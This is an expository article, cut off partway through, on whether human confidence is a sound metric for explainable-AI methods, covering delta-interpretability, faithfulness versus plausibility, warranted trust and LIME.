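# Human Confidence as a Measure of Explanation Methods

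## Why explanations of a model are hard to grade

An explanation method produces an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. People mostly want such accounts for complex models, whose workings they cannot follow directly, such as a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. The field that builds these methods is called explainable AI (XAI), and many of its researchers also call it interpretability.

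Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explanations are needed because people cannot fully specify what they want from a model, a problem they call incompleteness. Nobody can list every situation in which a complicated system might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to turn into a formula. An explanation lets a person at least check whether the model's reasoning is sound. But this check only helps if the explanation is accurate, and the field has no agreed score for an explanation's accuracy.

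In 2017 Dhurandhar and colleagues at IBM Research proposed that in such cases an explanation can be judged by whether it increases human confidence in the explanation method or in the model. A rise in confidence is fairly easy to record, but it is much less clear what it shows about the explanation's correctness.

### A word list without an answer key

Suppose a shop has a text classifier that sorts customers' messages into complaints and everything else. One message reads, "Parcel came late with a broken lid." The classifier labels it a complaint, with a probability of 0.97. An employee wants to know why, so she runs an explanation method and gets a list of words with a number beside each.

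One simple way to make such a list is to delete each word in turn, run the classifier again and record how far the probability drops. If it drops from 0.97 to 0.95 without "late" and to 0.94 without "broken", the words score 0.02 and 0.03, as if neither mattered much. But deleting both lowers the probability to 0.20, because either word alone was enough to keep it high. A second method uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. It averages the drop from deleting each word over every order in which the words could be deleted. Deleting "late" lowers the probability by 0.02 if it is deleted first and by 0.74 if "broken" is already gone, so its score is 0.38. The same calculation gives "broken" a score of 0.39.

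Both methods did their arithmetic correctly, and yet an employee who reads the first list will think that "late" hardly mattered, while one who reads the second will think it was half the story. There is nowhere to look up the right answer. Grading the classifier itself is easy by comparison: staff read a few hundred messages, mark the complaints and count how often the classifier agrees with them. They cannot mark up the decisive words in the same way. An employee can underline the words that made *her* call the message a complaint, but those are her reasons, and the classifier may work from something else. Nor does it help much that the shop can inspect every number inside the classifier, since no one can simply read off from millions of them which words did the work. (If someone could, the shop would hardly need the explanation method.)

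Christoph Molnar writes in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations, meaning no known right answers to compare them with. Researchers can only generate something like a ground truth with simulated data. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text models, checking an explanation against the model is trivial for some kinds of explanation but can be very challenging for those that score the input features, as the shop's word list does.

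Researchers have proposed many substitutes for the missing answer key, but they have not agreed on a single score. Dembinsky et al. (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted the proposed metrics into 41 groups. Some of these metrics are formal tests that compare the explanation with the model.

### Three things "correct" can mean

Part of the trouble is that people who ask whether an explanation is "correct" may be asking about three different things.

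They may be asking whether the explanation is true of the model, that is, whether "late" and "broken" drove the classifier's output. They may be asking whether the output is true of the world, that is, whether this customer is complaining. Or they may be asking whether the user has come away with an accurate picture of the model. The employee who has read the list now believes that the classifier reacts to words for delay and damage, and what she predicts from this about the next message can be right or wrong.

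An explanation that is true of a model can lower a person's confidence in it, even when the model's output is right. Suppose most complaints in the classifier's training data quoted an order number, and the classifier learned to identify complaints that way. An explanation that put the order number at the top of the list would be true of the model, and the output might be right for this message and most others. But the explanation should make the employee trust the classifier less, because sooner or later a customer will quote an order number in a thank-you note. A list with "late" and "broken" at the top would reassure her, even though it would be false.

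Most user studies test the second or third sense. They record whether people reach better decisions with the model's help, or whether people can say what the model will do. User studies rarely test the first sense. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies and lists just one that measured whether the reasons in the explanation matched the model's own reasoning. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviews 21 comparative studies from conferences on human-computer interaction and recommender systems, and lists only two in which the experimenters varied how closely the explanation followed the model. A result in one sense does not carry over to the others, so every section below states which sense its studies test.

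### What the terms mean

*Human confidence* is how strongly a person believes that the complex model or the explanation method is reliable. Studies most often measure it with a rating scale and often call it trust, but definitions of trust vary. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) defines it as a combination of confidence in the model's accuracy, personal comfort with understanding and using it, and willingness to let it make decisions. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define trust as perceived confidence in a system's competence. They reserve "confidence" for the user's belief that a particular decision is correct, so a doctor can be confident in a diagnosis without trusting the software.

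The *confidence score* differs from all of these because it is the probability that a model assigns to its own output (0.97 in the shop's case), not a measure of any person's belief. But the score and people's beliefs can affect each other. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 72 participants in which users' trust rose in line with the scores they saw.

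*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the complex model used to reach its output. This is the first sense of "correct", and it has no answer key. *Fidelity*, despite the similar name, is how often an explanation, used as a simple model itself, gives the same output as the complex model. Suppose a classifier's explanation is the rule "if the message contains *late*, *broken* or *refund*, it is a complaint". If the rule agrees with the classifier on 95 of 100 messages, its fidelity is 95%. Anyone can compute this without looking inside the classifier.

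Molnar calls an explanation with low fidelity useless for explaining the model, but high fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. The classifier that relies on order numbers could agree with the rule 95 times out of 100 just because people who write "late" and "broken" also tend to quote their order number. Molnar notes that two models can use different features and still make similar predictions, as the rule and the classifier would here.

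*Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) points out that users can find an explanation understandable, trustworthy and sufficient even when it misrepresents the model. Researchers check for plausibility, or something close to it, far more often than for faithfulness. In the healthcare review, 25 of the 82 studies looked at whether the explanation contained what the user expected to see, while only one measured whether it was correct about the model. The reviewers first defined "explanation power" as whether the reasons make the user understand what the model considered. After reading the studies, they redefined it as whether the reasons can make the user accept the prediction, because many of the studies discussed that.

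*Reliance* is what people do with a model's output, such as accepting or overriding it, rather than what they say they believe. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, distinguishes over-reliance, where a person follows the model when it is wrong, from under-reliance, where a person ignores the model when it is right. *Appropriate trust* means accepting the output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

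A simple measure of this is *discrimination*, the rate at which people accept correct outputs minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones scores 30 percentage points. Someone who accepts every output scores zero, even if she gives a high trust rating at the end.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they have to do. In the most demanding kind, real users do the real task. For a diagnostic system, researchers have doctors make diagnoses with it and check whether its explanations help, for example by leading them to catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that an important baseline is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. These studies are expensive and take up the time of busy doctors.

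The middle level still uses people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and say what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. The two simulation tasks test the user's picture of the model, the third sense of "correct". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, also describes prediction tasks as a promising way to study that picture, especially when followed by interviews.

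At the third level, researchers use no human subjects and instead compute a formal property as a stand-in for quality. For example, if earlier experiments have shown that people can follow decision trees, a shallower tree might get a better score. Such a stand-in may not measure faithfulness, and a very shallow tree can misdescribe the model badly. Other measures at this level do compare the explanation with the model, so we can't tell which sense of "correct" an evaluation tests just from knowing that it is formal.

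Researchers can collect confidence ratings at different levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim's evaluation scheme. They can give a radiologist a trust questionnaire after a day of real diagnoses, or show an online volunteer a toy example and ask the same questions. But even the radiologist's rating is weaker evidence than Doshi-Velez and Kim intend for the top level, which measures how well the task went. A rating is most like a forced choice, because in both the participant looks at the explanation and reports an impression. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe the forced choice as a basic test of face validity made quantitative, meaning that it records whether the explanation looks right to people. They also complain that much of the existing work on interpretability relies on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

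### How often researchers measure trust or confidence

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, asked 128 participants to rate visualizations from explanation methods, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. On a five-point scale, average perceived trust rose from 3.76 without the text to 4.01 with it, and perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96. Participants felt somewhat better informed and more trusting, but their ratings would have been the same if the texts had been wrong about the underlying models and nobody had noticed.

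The newest count of such measures, by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, covers 82 studies, all in healthcare. They report that 31 measured trust, but their breakdown and table both add up to 29, so the share is between 35% and 38%. Users' confidence in a decision was measured in 22 studies, and actual performance on the task in 23. The reviewers list only two studies under reliance, which slightly undercounts those that measured behaviour, because about ten more recorded whether users shifted towards the model's answer or agreed with it, and these were filed under explanation power. Understanding was measured no better than trust. Of the 33 studies that evaluated it, 17 relied only on users' own reports of how well they understood, and only two used questionnaires to test users' picture of the model.

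Reviews that are not confined to healthcare give different shares, partly because of how the reviewers searched:

| Review | What it covers | Trust as a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sperrle and colleagues | 21 comparative studies, 2015–2019 | 15 (trust in the model) |
| Rong and colleagues | 97 papers with user studies | 31 |
| Kim and colleagues | 77 studies in 73 papers | 46 (trust in the system) |
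| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 healthcare studies | 29 or 31 |

The figure from Kim and colleagues is probably too high for the field as a whole, because they used "trust" as a search term, which they acknowledge skewed their sample. Still, all four shares are about three in ten or higher, so trust is a common measure. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) also cites a review that found many studies relied heavily on subjective ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence, which makes it hard to compare explanation methods across studies.

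Studies also usually ask about trust in the model rather than trust in the explanation. Of the 21 studies that Sperrle and colleagues reviewed, 17 included explanations, and only three of those 17 asked about trust in the explanation. A participant who rates their trust in the model may be reacting to its accuracy, the look of the interface or the explanation, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which.

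These shares cover only studies that involved people, and many papers on explanation methods involve none. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainability and could confirm a test with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is best treated as a minimum, because they only checked the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", and a paper can report a small user study without mentioning it in the abstract. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five evaluated with users. The share for the whole field is probably between the two. Even among the 128, Suh and colleagues found some evaluations that amounted to asking "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?"

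*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* reports that most trust studies aim to increase users' trust by giving them an explanation. It treats calibration, where users learn when to trust the model and when to be cautious, as a subset of that work.

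## The formal argument for human confidence, and objections in principle

The proposal to judge explanations by human confidence comes from a 2017 workshop paper by Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*. The paper is mainly about a formal definition that scores explanation methods by how much they help someone with a task. It introduces confidence only towards the end, for cases where there is no task to score.

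They insist on a task because people who ask for an explanation usually want one that is relevant to what they are doing. Without a task, they argue, anything could count as an explanation of anything else, and the idea of explanation would be pointless.

### Scoring an explanation by the help it gives

The definition starts with a *target model*, which is the person or simpler model that receives the explanation. A researcher measures how often the target model gets the task wrong, lets the explanation method pass on its information, and then measures again. The method is *δ-interpretable* (δ is the Greek letter delta) if

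error afterwards ≤ δ × error before

Both errors are averages over the cases that matter to the user. A δ of 0.5 means that the explanation at least halved the error. A δ of 1 means only that the error did not increase, and a δ above 1 allows for the target model's error to have increased. Strictly, a method that is 0.5-interpretable is also 0.8-interpretable, but in the published examples δ is the error after the explanation divided by the error before it.

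In *TIP*, a much longer version of the paper, Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018) compare the explanation method to a teacher, the target model to a student, and the researcher to a parent who tests the student before and after the lesson. If the student gets worse, they call the teacher "interpretable but bad".

The student can be a piece of software. In one example, the target model is a simple linear formula that predicts people's healthcare costs with an average error of 103.64% of mean spending. A selection procedure picked 19 useful diagnosis groups from a more complex model and added them to the formula. The error fell to 95.83%, so δ is 0.925. (The complex model's own error was 96.52%, slightly higher than the student's.) The target model has to remain the same kind of model throughout, so the information must come in a form it can use. A linear formula, for example, can take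 on new weights but not a neural network's layers.

Two of the published cases have people as the target model. In one, a semiconductor engineer wanted to find out what was going wrong in his process, and had data on 8,926 wafers, each with thousands of measurements such as temperatures and gas flows. The researchers fitted a very short list of rules to the data and showed it to him. He worked out that some gas flows were at fault and fixed them, and the share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%. The share out of specification fell from 20% to 19%, so δ = 19/20 = 0.95.

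In the other case, an online study by a different group, 47 students answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a patient with certain symptoms had a disease. Students given the rules as a decision set, a collection of separate if-then rules, got 97% right. Guessing would get 50% right, so the error fell from 50% to 3%, and δ = 3/50 = 0.06. With a decision list, where the rules come in a fixed order, students got 82% right and δ was 0.36.

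These numbers are slightly weaker evidence than they appear. The 50% is what blind guessing would produce, and nobody measured how the students did without the rules. The wafer figure comes from one engineer at one plant, where yield might have changed by a point for some other reason. Still, both cases have a standard that doesn't depend on what the user believes, such as whether a wafer is within specification.

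But neither case tests whether an explanation is true of a complex model. The engineer's repair showed that the rules were right about the *plant*, which is close to the second sense of "correct" from the previous section. In the 2018 version, Dhurandhar and colleagues treat the rule list as the complex model, so there was no separate model that the rules could have misdescribed.

### When there is no task to score

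If the employee in the complaints example just reads her list of words and goes back to work, there is no before-and-after error to compare. Dhurandhar and colleagues make two suggestions for such cases, in different parts of the 2017 paper.

In one, they discuss LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single input and reports which words carried the most weight. They write that when researchers offer explanations without an explicit metric, the expert's confidence *in the method* can serve as the metric that good explanations will improve. In the other, they discuss people who don't plan to act on an explanation, and write that there is probably still an implicit metric, such as human satisfaction. For explanations of individual classifications, they write that this metric is "the human confidence in the complex model".

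The paper does not discuss the difference between confidence in the explanation method and confidence in the model, though the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the employee learns that the classifier identifies complaints by their order numbers. She may well be impressed with the explanation method for revealing this, but stop trusting the classifier. The explanation would then score well on her confidence in the method and badly on her confidence in the model.

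It also gives no method for converting confidence into a δ. The definition needs an error that can shrink, so someone would have to treat a rating of 6 out of 10 as a shortfall of 4. If an explanation raised the rating to 8, the shortfall would fall from 4 to 2, and δ would be 0.5. A δ can be calculated this way, but a rating below 10 isn't necessarily an error. Twenty faulty wafers in a hundred are twenty failures whatever the engineer thinks of them, whereas a rating of 6 might be accurate for a classifier that is right 60% of the time.

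No δ in either version's table comes from measured confidence. The five rows of the 2017 table use errors in predicted medical costs, classification errors (twice), wafer yield and a measure called feature recall. The 2018 table adds fidelity and a travel company's sales conversion rate. So the confidence metric's proposers never published a test of it.

### The 2018 revision and a misread experiment

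The 2018 version keeps the sentence about the expert's confidence in the method but drops the one about human confidence in the complex model. In a new passage, Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that the only way to know you understand a concept is to test yourself on a relevant task. This argument is hard to reconcile with a metric that consists of how confident somebody feels.

Confidence does return elsewhere in the new version, under the heading "Matching Belief". According to that section, the way to measure improvement is sometimes to check whether the target model captures what people already believe. Its example is an experiment on book reviews from the paper that introduced LIME. The experiment measured feature recall, the share of the truly important words that an explanation finds, described there as "a proxy for human confidence in a model". LIME's explanations missed 7.9% of the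 important words and a random selection missed 82.6%, so δ is 7.9/82.6, or about 0.1.

Whether this has anything to do with human confidence depends on who decided which words were important. The 2018 version says that human experts did, but *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the LIME paper, describes a different procedure. The researchers trained two kinds of classifier simple enough to read directly, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, and limited them to ten words per review. The "gold" set was the words each classifier used, not words chosen by experts. LIME recovered more than 90% of the gold words for both classifiers, on book reviews and on DVD reviews. The experiment's stated purpose was to test whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

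The number that Dhurandhar and colleagues propose as a proxy for human confidence is therefore a measure of faithfulness, in the special case where the features that matter to the model are already known. Suppose a review classifier had learned to rely on the publisher's name. An explanation that listed the name would score higher for it under Ribeiro and colleagues' method, but lower if experts had chosen the correct features, because no expert would pick a publisher's name as a sign of a happy reader. The mistake seems to have been introduced in the revision, since the 2017 text mentions only the "true important features" and not experts.

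The fidelity row in the 2018 table is for a method that extracts a decision tree from a more complex model, a random forest that predicts diabetes. An ordinary decision tree agreed with the forest 85% of the time and the extracted tree 94%, so disagreement fell from 15% to 6% and δ is 0.4. The table gives the target model as "Human", though the numbers are for two trees. Still, the row shows that a researcher can choose a metric that concerns the complex model and use it in the framework.

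### Why a false explanation can score well

The inequality does not depend on whether the information is true. Dhurandhar and colleagues even allow for a procedure that has no access to a complex model and works as an oracle "conjuring up useful information". They did add a condition for robustness, which compares the target model's error on ordinary cases with its error on altered ones and requires the gap to be at most γ (gamma) times what it was before. One training technique for neural networks gets a γ of 0.8 and a δ of 1.27, which means it made the network more robust but less accurate. They did not add a condition for faithfulness, though they could have done so in much the same way.

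This matters less when there is a real task. If the rule list had given the temperature as the cause when the fault was in the gas flows, the engineer would have adjusted the wrong thing, and his yield would probably have stayed at 80% or dropped. People who act on false information tend to do worse, which increases the measured error.

A confidence rating has no such safeguard. In the earlier example of the classifier that relies on order numbers, the employee's confidence might start at 6 out of 10. A true explanation puts the order number at the top, and her rating drops to 3. The shortfall grows from 4 to 7, so δ is 1.75. A false explanation puts "late" and "broken" at the top, and her rating rises to 9. The shortfall shrinks from 4 to 1, so δ is 0.25. By this measure, the false explanation is seven times better than the true one.

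What should her confidence have done? Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, take up the common claim that explanations are there to increase trust, and they amend it. An explanation should increase trust in a trustworthy model and increase *distrust* in an untrustworthy one. If we also ask whether the explanation is true, there are four cases. (A sound model here is one whose way of reaching its outputs will hold up on new cases.)

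| | Sound model | Unsound model |
|---|---|---|
| **True explanation** | Confidence in the model should rise. A rise improves the score. | Confidence should fall. A rise improves the score. |
| **False explanation** | Confidence should stay where it was, because a false explanation is no evidence about the model. A rise improves the score. | Confidence should not rise. A rise improves the score. |

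The score and the right response agree in only one cell. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes the problem in the top-right cell for metrics that compare explanations with human expectations. A model may work in a way that has little to do with human knowledge, and a faithful explanation of it will then look implausible and get an unfairly low score.

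In the bottom left, a false explanation may do no damage for a while. The employee trusts a classifier that deserves it, but her reason has nothing to do with how the classifier works, so she may go on trusting it after an update has made it unreliable. In the bottom right, people get hurt. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case of all.

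The table describes how confidence should move in someone who knows enough to judge the model's reasoning, and even the top left cell depends on this. According to Jacovi and Miller, seeing a model's reasoning produces trust only if the user understands it and it matches her idea of good reasoning. A layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in a specialist task won't gain this kind of trust, however simple the model is. An expert could also reject a sound model because it uses a real pattern she has never heard of.

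A model can also be sound for one purpose and unsound for another. Jacovi and Miller imagine a classifier that does no better than a coin toss overall, with an explanation that shows which inputs the classifier is more likely to get right. Suppose a credit model is right about 90% of applicants in one region and 10% in another of the same size. A loan officer who learns this should trust the model more in the first region and less in the second, but a single rating of her confidence in the model would hide both changes. Jacovi and Miller therefore want researchers to state exactly what the user is trusting the model to do, which they call the contract.

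### What happens when approval decides which methods survive

The problems so far have been with single explanations. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) considers what happens to a whole field when researchers choose methods by how people react to them.

Herman distinguishes between descriptive explanations, which follow the complex model as closely as their format allows, and persuasive ones, which follow it less closely to suit the user. A persuasive explanation can be honest, as when a researcher cuts a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can read it. But people understand and trust a model better when it matches what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, then at some point an explanation will score better by matching them than by following the model.

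Researchers then publish the methods that score best, and others copy them. The methods increasingly fit human bias, though no one intends this. Herman notes that this is less of a problem in a field like machine translation, because success there means matching human performance.

Her position paper has no data showing that this has happened, and she states the main premise as an "if". But the mechanism requires only that people prefer explanations that fit their expectations and that researchers keep whatever people prefer. Adopting human confidence as the field's metric would commit researchers to the second condition.

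Herman suggests two remedies. One is to split the work in two, so that researchers first build the most faithful explanation they can and test it without people, and only then simplify it and test it on users. Anyone can then see how much accuracy was lost in the second step. The other is to write the user's bias into the formula that produces the explanation, for example as a penalty

C × Σ (user's expected output − explanation's output)²

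where C, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the user prefers her own judgement to the explanation. A large C pulls the explanation towards what she already believes, but by an amount that the researcher has set and can report. Herman admits that this only covers the biases someone has thought to include, and that recording what a user knows is expensive. Splitting the work looks far more practical.

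### Can people judge faithfulness at all?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They reason that someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People therefore judge an explanation's plausibility instead. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare an explanation with words that people have marked as important. Models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake should differ from a person's reasons for the right answer.

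The premise is a bit too strong, since understanding comes in degrees. An engineer who partly understands a classifier can delete a word and see how the output changes. But the conclusion still holds, because her evidence is then the result of the deletion, not her impression of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they want tests that measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

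*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a related objection that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" actually tests the complex model's accuracy.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that persuasion is a goal of whoever supplies an explanation. The person receiving it wants to understand how the decision was made, and gains nothing from being persuaded that it was right.

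The paper illustrates this with an invented film review. The reviewer found a movie about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The classifier has two parts, one that selects words and one that classifies the review from those words alone. The developers trained the selecting part to imitate the words people give as reasons. That part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it predicts "negative". But people rarely give a country's name as their reason, so it sends "disappointed" to the second part instead. The user sees what looks like a harmless mistake over one ambiguous word and doesn't learn that "Iran" decided the result, which is what she most needed to know. Her confidence in the system might hardly suffer.

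*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which builds on Jacovi and Goldberg, states the general requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. A low confidence rating does not refute an explanation, because people can give one to a true explanation they find unwelcome just as easily as to a false one that is clumsy. Dhurandhar and colleagues required a task to avoid a very similar situation.

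### Trust that depends on the model

Jacovi and Miller still want to measure trust, but they also ask what causes it. They call trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing what the model can do would change how much the user trusts it. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But if someone made the model worse without changing the interface, this user would trust it as much as before.

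The definition leads to a simple experiment. A researcher measures the user's trust, changes the model's ability (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measures the trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. If the employee rates the complaints classifier 8 out of 10, and still rates it 8 after the researcher has secretly replaced it with a far worse one, her confidence came from something other than the classifier's ability, such as the tidy look of the word list.

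This would be better than recording a rise in trust, but users who see the outputs may notice that a handicapped model keeps making silly mistakes and lose trust for that reason, regardless of the explanations. To measure the explanations' effect, a researcher would have to run the same experiment on a second group without explanations and compare the two drops in trust. Trust can also be at the right level without being warranted, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes. For example, a user who trusts a model because they like its interface may happen to be using an excellent model.

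Jacovi and Miller also hold that trust requires risk. A user who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing if the model is wrong, isn't depending on it. They conclude that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, which would rule out a fair number of online rating studies.

### Measuring usefulness instead

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that most researchers should stop measuring trust. They trace the habit to the developers of early recommender and expert systems, who needed a sceptical public to accept their products and used explanations to persuade people. They think trust should grow as people use a system and find it reliable. In their view, designing explanations to maximise trust skips this process and is a form of "metric hacking". They would measure trust only in long-running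 studies of a whole system in real use.

For everything else they recommend a controlled experiment. Everyone does the same task with the model's help, and a randomly chosen group also gets the explanation. It is also useful to know how well people do alone and how well the model does alone, because if the model alone does best, the sensible thing may be to automate the task and forget about the explanation. (Davis and colleagues add that a result with no significant difference falsifies the claim that the explanation is useful. That goes too far, since a small study can easily miss a real benefit.)

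This is nearly the original δ with a control group added. Dividing the error of the group with explanations by the error of the group without them gives the same kind of ratio. The objection applies only to the extension to cases where there is no task.

One of the tasks that Davis and colleagues suggest would still give confidence a role. Users accept or reject each of the model's outputs, and the researcher counts how many of their final decisions are right. Suppose the complaints classifier labels 100 messages and gets 90 right. Without explanations, the employee accepts every label and makes 10 errors. With explanations, she wrongly rejects 5 correct labels and accepts 2 wrong ones, so she makes 7 errors and δ is 0.7. In this task, her confidence in each output is a judgement that can be wrong, so more confidence is not automatically better.

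Usefulness also has a flaw as a measure, which Jacovi and Goldberg showed with another invented example. Imagine a system that highlights words in a text and presents them as the reason for the model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and they do better. If the classifier gets 80 of 100 messages right, an employee who accepts everything makes 20 errors, while one who reverses every label that comes with highlighted punctuation makes none. That gives a δ of 0, the best possible score, for explanations that are random by design and do not accurately describe the model.

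Whoever built such a system would need to know in advance when the classifier was wrong, so nobody will encounter it in this pure form. Jacovi and Goldberg overstate the case when they argue that *any* correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance. Suppose the highlights look silly for 30% of the 80 right labels and 50% of the 20 wrong ones. An employee who reverses every label with silly highlights would spoil 24 correct labels and let 10 wrong ones through. She would make 34 errors, while accepting every label would leave 20. This doesn't affect the main point, which is that better decisions show that an explanation carried some useful signal, but the signal need not describe the model.

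Choosing a task about the model itself avoids this problem. Davis and colleagues also suggest some tasks of this kind. In one, users study a model that relies on a quirk in its data, such as recognising trains by the rails, and have to describe what it is doing. Random highlights would not help them do that. Such a task tests the user's picture of the model, the third sense of "correct", and is much more likely to expose a false explanation.

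### What can be said for confidence

Confidence still matters, because explanations are for people, and one that nobody can follow or accept is of little use, however faithful it is. Dembinsky et al. report that most authors include plausibility among the qualities they want from an explanation, because a plausible explanation is easier to accept and interpret. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brings findings from the social sciences to the subject, argues that if the aim is to build trust, qualities such as simplicity may matter as much as, or more than, how likely the explanation is to be right. A simple explanation that people understand and accept may build more trust than one that is more likely to be right, which is exactly what worries Herman.

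Confidence also matters because, as Ribeiro and colleagues observe, people won't use a model, or act on a prediction, that they don't trust. The 2018 paper by Dhurandhar and colleagues gives an example, again from chip manufacturing. The task was to predict whether the amount of metal etched from each wafer was within specification. A neural network got 91.2% right, but the engineer preferred a decision tree, which he could understand and which got 74.3% right. The researchers used the network to help train a better tree, which got 77.1% right, still 14 points short of the network. The engineer's choice was sensible, since he also wanted ideas for improving the process. Even so, an explanation that gave him well-founded confidence in the network might have been worth more than the improvement to the tree.

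Davis and colleagues' advice to let trust grow through experience doesn't quite deal with this, because someone has to be confident enough to try a system before she has any experience of it.

Experts also know things that no formula includes. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a case in which patients' ID numbers happened to be strongly correlated with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data, so the model's accuracy looked fine. But a doctor who saw "patient ID" in an explanation would know at once that something was wrong, because an ID number can't make anyone ill. Similarly, someone choosing between two content recommenders may prefer the less accurate one if the other relies on signs of clickbait, which can drive users away in the long run.

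These are good reasons to ask experts what they think of an explanation. But in the patient ID case, the doctor's knowledge lowers her confidence in the model, and a metric that counts only gains in confidence would score her discovery as a failure. The next section describes people who lost trust in flawed models for the same kind of reason after seeing explanations of them. The doctor's confidence in the explanation method is a better measure here, because she has just seen the method find a fault. That may be a reason to prefer the wording kept in the 2018 version.

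The choice of rater also matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models give for their own answers, argues that plausibility ratings depend on the rater's expertise and background, and that researchers should account for this when collecting and assessing them. Dhurandhar and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that people with expertise in a field may be able to take in more detail. Yet they refer to experts in one of their two sentences on confidence and to humans in general in the other, although a doctor and a passer-by would react very differently to "patient ID".

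More recent defenders of plausibility have tended to combine it with other requirements. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues for explanations that are plausible in the user's context rather than ones that correspond strictly to the algorithm. Some of the experts consulted for it were uneasy about this, and one warned that in medicine a false explanation could be the more fatal kind. The paper therefore lists plausibility as only one of five separate criteria, which also include truthfulness.

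Luss and Dhurandhar, two of the original IBM authors, later co-wrote *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) with Doshi-Velez and others. The paper argues that researchers should weigh the criteria for a good explanation according to what people will use it for, such as debugging a model or supporting a decision. On that view, confidence could be a reasonable measure when a hospital has already established by other means that a model is sound and wants its doctors to use it. But maximising confidence would be terrible for a developer looking for bugs, who needs explanations that lower her confidence whenever something is wrong.

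## Experiments in which explanations changed trust for good reason

When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, they tested it on people using models whose quality they already knew. This let them judge whether a participant's trust was right or wrong, which is impossible from a confidence rating alone. Their experiments are some of the best evidence that trust can carry information about a model. In one of them, a good explanation also failed the confidence metric.

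### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain a single output, it makes many altered copies of the input, runs the complex model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post introducing the method, uses the sentence "I hate this movie". Each copy leaves out one or more words, as in "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate". If the classifier's output changes sharply whenever "hate" is missing and barely changes otherwise, the formula gives "hate" a large weight and the other words small ones. With a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

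Copies that are closer to the original count for more. LIME looks for the weights that minimise

Σ (closeness of the copy) × (complex model's output − formula's output)²

and keeps only a few words in the formula so that a person can read it. The result describes the model's behaviour near one input, so the next message may get quite a different list.

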